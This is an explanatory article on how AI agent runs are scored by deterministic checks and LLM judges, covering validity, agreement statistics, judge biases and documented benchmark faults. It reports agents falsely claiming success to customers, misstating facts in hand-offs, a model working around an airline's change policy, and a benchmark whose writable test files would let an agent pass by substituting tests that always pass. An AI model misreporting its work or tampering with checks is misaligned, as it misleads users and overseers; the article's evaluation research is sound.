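# Scoring AI agents with deterministic checks and LLM judges, and the problem of models judging models

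## Agent runs, scorers and what makes a score valid

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools in some environment. It might query a database, edit files or move money. Agent evaluation means running an agent on prepared tasks and giving each run a verdict or a number. Developers use the results to compare models and catch faults before release, and some training methods use the same kind of score as a reward.

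Most automatic scoring uses either a deterministic scorer or an LLM judge. A deterministic scorer is a program that applies fixed rules, such as a test suite or a database comparison, and always gives the same verdict on the same run. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a run or an output. The two make different kinds of mistakes. An LLM judge, unlike a deterministic scorer, is the same sort of system as the one under test, so it may get the same things wrong.

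### The parts of an evaluation

Terms vary between teams, but the definitions in Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* fit most published benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks for comparing agents). A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

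An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators usually run several trials of each task. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials succeeds in three in a row only 42% of the time, a large difference for a company that has to serve every customer.

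A scorer is anything that turns a run into a verdict or a number. Anthropic calls this a "grader" and allows a task to have several, each with its own list of assertions. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term "scorer". AISI's *Standard Scorers* covers both text-matching programs and model-graded scorers.

### A refund that policy only partly allows

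Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer wants $160 back, $100 for a coat returned within the allowed period and $60 for shoes bought in a final sale. Shop policy allows a refund only for the coat and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before touching the account. At the end of a correct run, the database contains a $100 refund and the customer knows that the shop will not refund the shoes. The agent says "refunded" in its last message.

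That message can appear even when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measures how often it happens on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the environment independently. Advani treats that gap as an observation rather than proof that independent checking prevents false success, since only one domain allowed it.

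The agent may also have paid out the full $160, against policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that made a similar error by cancelling a reservation that the rules did not allow it to cancel. The conversation ended smoothly and an LLM judge passed the run, but the run failed a check that compared the final database with the correct one.

Or the database may show exactly $100 while the agent has told the customer that all $160 is on its way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right final state by violating procedure. In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of an airline's loyalty scheme. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary describing her as a Gold member.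 The run earned full marks because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and that the database was unchanged.

A program can check much of the refund case. The shop's records show whether a refund exists and for how much, and the sequence of tool calls in the transcript shows whether the identity check came before the payment. Anthropic's guide contains a worked grader for a similar request. It checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, sets a limit of ten turns, and requires tool calls for identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. Such a list does not specify the order of the calls, so a shop that cares about the order has to write a separate rule for it.

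In the same worked example, an LLM judge assesses other criteria using a rubric, the written list of criteria it must apply. These include whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and whether it based its answer on the policy text it had retrieved.

Judging whether the agent misled the customer also requires reading its messages. A program could search the last message for "$160", but an honest refusal might contain that figure ("I can't refund the full $160") and a misleading message might not ("you'll see everything back on your card"). Cao and colleagues make the reading more systematic by comparing what the agent told the customer with the data it had retrieved, its statements about policy with the policy itself, its actions with the policy, and its claims about those actions with the tool calls it made. Programs can handle some of these comparisons where the constraint is exact.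 Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge for the rest.

### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic divides graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders include string matching, unit tests, inspection of tool calls and checks on the final state. They are fast and cheap to run, and their verdicts are easy to reproduce and debug. Their main weakness is brittleness, since a rule can reject a valid solution its author did not foresee. A deterministic check can also be wrong, and a program that reads the wrong database field will repeat the same error every time.

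Model-based graders can score a run against a rubric, compare two outputs, or compare an output with a reference answer. They can handle free-form text and tasks with many acceptable solutions. But they cost more to run than code-based graders, may give a different verdict when run again on the same output, and need calibration against human graders before anyone can rely on them.

Human graders range from crowdworkers to specialists in the field. Anthropic describes their verdicts as the gold standard, but slow and expensive, and evaluators normally use them to test the other kinds of grader. The verdict treated as correct in such a test is called the reference label. Reference labels contain errors because people disagree. Two experienced support managers might well disagree on whether "your money is on its way" misleads a customer who is getting only a partial refund. Anthropic advises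 writing tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict.

LLM judges spread after 2023 because human grading was too slow and expensive to run continuously and rule-based metrics handled open-ended text badly (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Agreement on which reply people prefer doesn't show that an LLM judge can tell whether an agent paid the right refund.

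### Counting a scorer's errors

A scorer gives a false pass when it marks a failed run as a success, and a false fail when it marks a successful run as a failure. The two errors have different consequences. In the refund case, false passes could lead the shop to deploy an agent that misleads its customers, while false fails could lead it to reject a good agent or spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist.

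To estimate both error rates, an evaluator collects reference labels for a sample of runs and compares the labels with the scorer's verdicts. The invented counts below compare an LLM judge's verdicts with those of a group of human experts on the same 100 refund runs.

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge: pass | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 8 | 10 |
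| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge made 12 false passes and 2 false fails. Its precision, the share of its passes that the experts confirm, is 78/90, or 0.87. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passes, is 78/80, or 0.98. Both figures are high, but they describe how well the judge identifies successes. For a team that wants to find failures, precision is 8/10 and recall is 8/20, so the judge missed 60% of the bad runs. Precision and recall are hard to interpret without knowing which class they refer to. Advani, for example, reports recall for false successes, the class that a monitoring system has to find.

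Raw agreement between the judge and the experts is (78 + 8)/100, or 0.86. This figure also makes the judge look better than it is. Because most of the runs succeeded, a scorer that passed every run would reach 0.80 on the same sample.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were independent. Here the judge passes 90% of runs and the experts pass 80%. By chance alone, both would pass a run with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so p_e is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.46. This is a little under halfway between 0, which means agreement no better than chance and is what the scorer that passes everything gets, and 1, which means perfect agreement.

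The same raw agreement can produce quite different kappas. In a hypothetical case from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so raw agreement is 0.85, almost the same as in the refund table. But one marks 30% of the recordings as abnormal and the other 45%, so the categories are more evenly balanced than in the refund table. Chance agreement is therefore only 0.52, and kappa is 0.69.

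Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a separate agreement figure for each category, calculated as twice the number of shared verdicts in that category divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For the refund runs, this gives 2 × 78 / (90 + 80), or 0.92, on successes, and 2 × 8 / (10 + 20), or 0.53, on failures. Raw agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted toward the more common category. When agents succeed most of the time, raw agreement therefore overstates how well a judge finds failures.

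Kappa gives false passes and false fails equal weight, and it measures agreement rather than truth. If a second LLM replaced the experts in the table, kappa would be calculated the same way, and a high value would show only that the two models agree. Repeating the test with a single judge does not solve this either, because a judge can return the same verdict every time and still be measuring politeness instead of what it is meant to score. Im uses measurement theory to distinguish reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from construct validity, which is agreement with what the measure is supposed to capture.

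### Outcome validity and task validity

Even when a scorer is accurate, its score may be weak evidence of the agent's ability, because the task may test that ability poorly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults to formulate two conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure. When both hold, whether an agent passes is evidence of whether it has that capability.

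In the refund case, the score lacks outcome validity if the scorer checks only that the ticket is closed, since the agent can close a ticket without paying the refund. It also lacks validity if the scorer requires one exact confirmation sentence and fails a correct run that words it differently. Yao and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own design, where full marks might be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent could violate policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, and the final database would still match.

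Task validity is easiest to break with a request that the agent should refuse. If the customer had asked for a refund on the shoes alone, the correct outcome would be an unchanged database, which an agent could produce by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. They class this as a failure of task validity because the agent reached the required result with no knowledge of ticketing rules, though one could instead call it a failure of outcome validity, since silence is not a proper refusal. A broken refund tool would also violate task validity, because an agent with the necessary skill could not complete the task.

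Later benchmark builders have adopted the two conditions. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, argues for task validity by linking every task to a capability in a taxonomy, and tests outcome validity partly by comparing LLM scores with human ones. The comparison with humans is the stronger evidence, because labelling a task with the capability it is supposed to require doesn't rule out a shortcut. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that consistent practices for valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge" in its request for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

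### When the grader is a model

If a program grades the refund, anyone can read its rules and check whether they match the shop's policy. An LLM judge has no comparable rules to inspect, even when its rubric is public, because the verdict depends on how the model interprets the rubric. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* states that when one model grades another, "the grader is the measurement instrument". The judge therefore needs to be tested as well.

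Suppose the shop's policy contains an ambiguous sentence about final-sale goods. The agent misreads it, refunds $160 and explains the decision confidently. A judge built on the same model misreads the sentence in the same way and passes the run. A second judge with the same weakness would agree, and kappa between the judges would be high. This is the problem of circularity, in which the standard for evaluating a model depends on that model or on one that shares its errors. A pass from such a judge shows that two models read the policy the same way, but it is unclear how much more it tells us about the agent.

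## How deterministic scorers work and how they go wrong

A deterministic scorer usually checks only part of a run, such as the agent's final message, the code it wrote, the state of the environment or the list of tool calls. Nothing outside that part can affect the score, so the choice of what to check matters as much as the rule used to check it.

### From run to verdict

String matching compares the text of the agent's answer with a stored answer. Whole-string matching passes an answer only when the two are identical, so "$100.00" fails against "$100" unless the test's author has listed both forms. Substring matching passes any answer that contains the stored text, including a refusal that mentions the amount. Zhu and colleagues also warn that an agent can pass a substring check by listing every possible answer.

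A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the bug fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if its changed code passes both sets.

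State comparison scores the state an agent leaves behind, regardless of how the agent got there. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks in workplace software such as messaging and scheduling tools, scores the difference between the starting and final states. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a check accept every final state a successful run could reach. They also recommend checking things the agent should have left alone, since an agent can delete an unrelated file while completing the task.

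A tool-call check searches the transcript for calls that the task requires or forbids. It can also check the order of the calls and their arguments, such as the amount of a refund. Designers often combine it with a state comparison. Inspect Evals, a library of benchmarks for the Inspect software, does this for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where a run succeeds only if the agent makes all the required calls correctly and the final state matches the desired one.

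Static analysis examines code without running it. In an example from Anthropic, a coding agent has to fix a login flaw, and three programs check its code: one for style, one for type errors and one for common security faults. Code can pass all three checks and still do the wrong thing, so evaluators normally use static analysis alongside tests.

For the refund task, a scorer might combine a state comparison with two rules about tool calls:

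```
function score_refund(start_db, end_db, calls):

    # Final state: one new refund and no other change
    expected = copy of start_db
    add refund(item = "coat", amount = 100) to expected
    if end_db ≠ expected:
        return FAIL

    # Forbidden call: no refund on the shoes at any point
    if calls contain process_refund(item = "shoes"):
        return FAIL

    # Required call and order: identity confirmed before payment
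    v = position of first verify_identity with result "confirmed"
    p = position of first process_refund
    if v does not exist or v > p:
        return FAIL

    return PASS
```

The forbidden-call rule covers a case that the database comparison misses. An agent could refund the shoes, notice the mistake and delete the refund, and the final database would still match. The last rule checks for the result "confirmed" because a call to the verification tool shows only that the agent tried to verify the customer.

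Even this short program scores some runs questionably. If the agent adds a harmless note to the customer's file, the databases differ and the run fails. The program also doesn't check the agent's messages, so a run can pass even if the agent has promised the customer all $160.

### Correct runs that fail

Coding benchmarks have the best-documented false fails. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Two years later it audited 138 of those 500, choosing problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

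In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that the task never specified. One task asks for a code-diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so if a working solution names the function differently, the import fails before any test runs. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality that the description did not request. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

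The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. Across the whole benchmark, the audit shows a fault rate of at least 16%.

Narrow tests also favour a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. A model without that memory could write an equally good fix and still fail the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

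OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. For its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

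Some of those faults produce false passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault human reviewers chose most often was low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix through. The figure was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The pass rates also suggest that the benchmark produces false passes as well as false failures. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones.

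State comparisons fail correct runs when the answer key is wrong or incomplete. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. One airline answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. Another accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones, which the policy also allowed. *SABER* estimates that such faults capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Many requests were also ambiguous. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" but have two on file, only one of which the benchmark accepted. Princeton's agent leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known faults and offers a cleaned set of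 the other 26.

Anthropic prepared its own corrected version of the airline tasks for τ²-bench, which had inherited many of the same faults. The effect of both sets of corrections on scores was large:

| Airline tasks | Agent's model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| τ-bench, corrected by Cuadron and colleagues | GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| τ²-bench, corrected by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
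| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |

Faulty scoring lowered every model's score and also distorted comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by six points on the original tasks but trailed it by almost seven on the corrected ones. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equal before the correction and were ten points apart after it. Both corrections also changed the tasks, for instance by clarifying requests, so the scorer does not account for the whole difference.

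Some failed runs are harder to classify. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes airline tasks in which the policy prohibited changes to basic economy reservations. When a customer asked for a change, the model sometimes cancelled the reservation and booked a new one for the desired date. In other runs it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed changes, and then changed the flight. The benchmark required a refusal, so these runs failed.

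Anthropic's engineering guide says that in one such case the model found a better solution for the user. The system card more cautiously describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Both readings are reasonable. The agent failed if the airline meant to stop holders of cheap tickets from changing flights by any route, but the verdict is a false fail if the airline meant to forbid only modifying a booking directly. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that no route to a change was acceptable. It advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

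### Failed runs that pass

Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of specific questions about a benchmark's tasks, scoring and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the effects of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

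An agent that gives empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because that share of the tasks is deliberately impossible. Its score is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Empty replies pass very few of the retail tasks, since only 6% of those are impossible. For a few other τ-bench tasks, the scorer searches the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them.

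KernelBench shows that a large number of tests can still cover too little. In this benchmark, agents write kernels, which are fast programs for graphics processors, and the scorer compares each kernel's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The numbers in the inputs vary, but their shape and memory layout never do, so a kernel that works only for the tested shape and layout passes every test. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of kernels, they found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

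Some checks look for a sign that usually accompanies success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One type of attack inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and infers hidden data from the delay. To detect this attack, the benchmark searched the database log for the word SLEEP, but the word appears there even if the command never runs. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

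The most complete failure was in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs ranging from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. Experienced engineers had verified its tests three times, but the tests were stored in a password-protected archive, and the agent could replace files in it without the password. An agent could substitute tests that always pass, such as `assert 1 == 1`, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but did not report that agents had earned their published scores this way.

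Benchmark maintainers have since repaired some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues helped fix CVE-Bench, and say that the checklist reduced its overestimate by 33 percentage points. Sierra, the company that publishes τ-bench, included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in its τ³-bench release. The corrections fix wrong answer keys and tighten the scoring criteria, but a database comparison alone still cannot distinguish a proper refusal from silence. OpenAI updated SWE-Lancer's dataset and results in July 2025, but a new dataset closes the loophole only if agents can no longer write to the test files. The 31-point figure for KernelBench applies to the version tested in 2025, and later versions would need their own test.

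### What project maintainers would accept

Even a sound set of tests may check only part of what the user wants. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, studied whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use.

METR's first attempt, its *Research Update* of August 2025, was small. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with the average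 of 1.3 hours that maintainers had taken to complete the original tasks.

For its larger study, from March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included 31 that had failed, as a check. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

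Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even allowing for inconsistent reviewers, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

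Maintainers rejected some pull requests for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a pull request as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were again about half those from the automated tests.

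The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR included 31 failed pull requests covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which found 82 tasks with tests that could reject a correct solution, because METR only judged whether particular rejected patches were acceptable. An agent may fail an unfair test with a patch that no maintainer would want anyway. OpenAI also concentrated on the tasks most likely to have faulty tests, and a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a false-fail rate of well over 10%.

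METR gives several caveats. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and a single harness. The maintainers worked on old versions of the code without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. If they did, the 68% baseline is too high and the models' corrected scores are too low. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

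In the same study, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR considers the evidence for this slower rise weak. The gap between the two rates themselves is much better supported, since it appears in all three projects.

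Whether these are false passes depends on what the score is meant to show. A fix rejected for clumsy code is a valid pass if a score of 60% means that the agent made 60% of the reported bugs disappear, but a false pass if it means that the project could use 60% of the agent's work.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

A deterministic scorer can give the same wrong verdict every time. Averaging over many verdicts reduces random noise, but if the answer key is wrong, more runs make the score more precise without correcting the error.

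The rules come from a person's judgment of what counts as success, and sensible people write different rules. The refund program fails an agent that refunds the shoes and then corrects its mistake, but another author might pass that run because the shop lost no money. Two groups repairing the same family of tasks in the airline benchmark disagreed in this way. Anthropic's system card treats cancelling and rebooking a basic economy ticket as a way around the policy, while Cuadron and colleagues' policy summary for one corrected task recommends it when the ticket cannot be modified. Writing the rule in code makes it explicit, but someone still has to decide what it should be, and tests written by a model reflect that model's judgment.

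Deterministic checks give repeatable results only if the environment stays the same. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, many checks look for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points.

Packaging the software in advance does not fully prevent this. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, needed repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine relied on something on the internet that had changed since their release. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match the tests, such as a request for a query in one database language and a test for output in another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved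 the most in the release's comparison, with its score rising by 12.1%.

### Testing the scorer before the agent

Many of these faults would show up in tests that cost almost nothing compared with a full evaluation. The simplest test is to run an agent that does nothing. This requires no model, and any task the agent passes should be checked. Some of these tasks may be sound, since leaving the database unchanged can be the correct outcome, but the result still shows how much of a real agent's score could come from inaction. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others lets readers see this.

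To check whether a scorer rejects correct work, evaluators can run it on a reference solution, which is known to be correct and should pass every check. If the reference solution fails, the fault lies in the scorer or the environment. Anthropic recommends having one for each task to prove that the task is solvable and the scorer is configured correctly. It also treats a 0% pass rate over many trials with a strong model as a likely sign of a broken task.

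To find a rule that is too strict, an evaluator has to try several valid solutions that differ in order, naming or approach. One reference solution is not enough. In SWE-bench, the original human patch is almost certain to pass its own tests because they were written with that patch in mind. Even the task that requires a function called `get_annotation` would pass this check. Cuadron and colleagues applied the same idea to some of their corrected answer keys, which list several acceptable sequences of actions where the original allowed one.

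A scorer should reject wrong solutions planted to test it. These work best when each one satisfies the scorer's rule but misses the rule's purpose. For KernelBench, that could be a kernel that works for only one input shape, and for CVE-Bench, a query that contains the word SLEEP but never executes it. The evaluator can also explicitly instruct an agent to pass without doing the task, which might have exposed the writable test files in SWE-Lancer.

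Six planted runs are enough to find two errors in the refund program:

| Planted run | Correct verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| It verifies the customer and refunds $100 for the coat | Pass | Pass |
| It refunds all $160 | Fail | Fail |
| It refunds $100 before verifying the customer | Fail | Fail |
| It verifies the customer and refunds the coat in two payments of $50 | Pass, if the shop allows split refunds | Fail |
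| It verifies the customer, refunds $100 and promises $160 | Fail | Pass |

The false fail is easy to fix, because the program can add up the refunds for each item before comparing the total with $100. The false pass is harder to fix, because the error is in what the agent told the customer, and catching it reliably takes a person or an LLM judge.

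## How LLM judges work and what they cannot see

Whether an LLM judge catches the false promise of $160 depends on what its prompt contains, what form the verdict must take and how a program reads the reply.

### The parts of a judge

Some judges see only the user's request and the agent's last message. Others also see the transcript, the final database or the files the agent produced. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, uses both arrangements. When its judge has the tool record, it decides whether the record supports every factual claim in the answer. Otherwise, it decides only whether the answer is correct. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, the judge sees the completion criteria and a list of changes to the database. Its developers gave the same material to the human experts they compared with the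 judge, so that differences in information would not cause disagreements.

The rubric may require one overall verdict or list separate criteria. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, uses short true-or-false statements. Its judge checks one statement at a time, and the task passes only if every statement does. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that checking several criteria in one request is cheaper but somewhat less accurate. A rubric also has to specify how to score partly finished work. The judge prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for example, counts a partly satisfied criterion as 0.

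A judge's verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. A score needs a cut-off to separate passes from failures. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) grades runs on five scales from 1 to 5 and converts the results into pass or fail. One of its five judges, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on every scale, so a run could reach the same cut-off more easily with that judge. An evaluator would need human labels to tell whether that judge is too lenient or the others are too strict. Choosing between two answers requires no cut-off, but the better one may still be a failure.

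Most judges also write an explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares several formats, including one with no explanation and one that puts the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have contributed to it.

A program then has to extract the verdict from the reply. If it searched for the word "pass", it would count "this run does not pass" as a pass. *AJ-Bench* (2026) therefore requires the judge to end with one of two fixed markers and write nothing after it. *ShellBench* allows up to two corrections if the format is wrong. A long reply can also reach the output limit before the judge states a verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) switched off the built-in reasoning of several models partly to prevent this.

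For the refund case, a judge prompt covering one criterion might look like this:

```
Check one customer-support run against one criterion.

CRITERION
By the end of the conversation, the agent has correctly told
the customer what the shop will refund and what it will not.

EVIDENCE
Shop policy: {policy}
Transcript, with tool calls and results: {transcript}
Refunds in the final database: {refunds}

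RULES
1. Judge only this criterion. Ignore tone and length.
2. If the criterion is only partly met, the verdict is "fail".
3. The agent's statements are claims, not evidence. Check them
   against the tool results and the database.
4. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the verdict is
   "unclear".

Quote the message that decides the matter and explain your
verdict in one or two sentences. Then end with one line:
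{"verdict": "pass"}, {"verdict": "fail"} or {"verdict": "unclear"}
```

The words "by the end of the conversation" mean that an agent can promise $160, correct itself and still pass. A shop that wanted to fail that agent would need a stricter criterion. Rule 2 applies when the agent confirms the refund for the coat but never mentions the shoes. Under Rule 4, the evaluator decides how to count an unclear run, and *ShellBench* counts such runs as not passing.

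Rule 3 addresses an error that *OmniStepBench* (2026) documents. The paper used a second model to audit suspicious positive scores and found 143 that the evidence did not support. In many of them, the judge had mistaken plausible text for work the agent had done. The auditor was also a language model, so 143 is not an exact count of the errors.

### Order, length, tone and leniency

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges favoured answers because of their position, their length or because the judge had written them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated many of the older bias tests on seven LLM judges. Each test takes a pair of answers, one known to be better, and changes something that should not affect the verdict. To separate bias from noise, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the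 same prompt twice.

Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond that noise for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, which are older. But Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight newer systems called typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. All eight had a position bias, with effects of up to 24 in 100, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

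The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and combine the verdicts, but this can reduce accuracy on hard cases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of adversarial comparisons.

The evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). *Judging the Judges* added filler to answers and found that three judges preferred the longer version, while Claude leaned toward the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised a good answer for padding.

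These results can all be correct. Norman and colleagues measured a correlation across existing answers under a single rubric, which does not test the effect of padding a particular answer. Older tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well and found this bias.

A confident tone can also influence a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate answer more assertive and measured how far the outcome moved. The shift was about 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt and at most 2 under the most resistant prompt. Emotional wording had a larger effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the rewriting could also have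 made the answers less clear.

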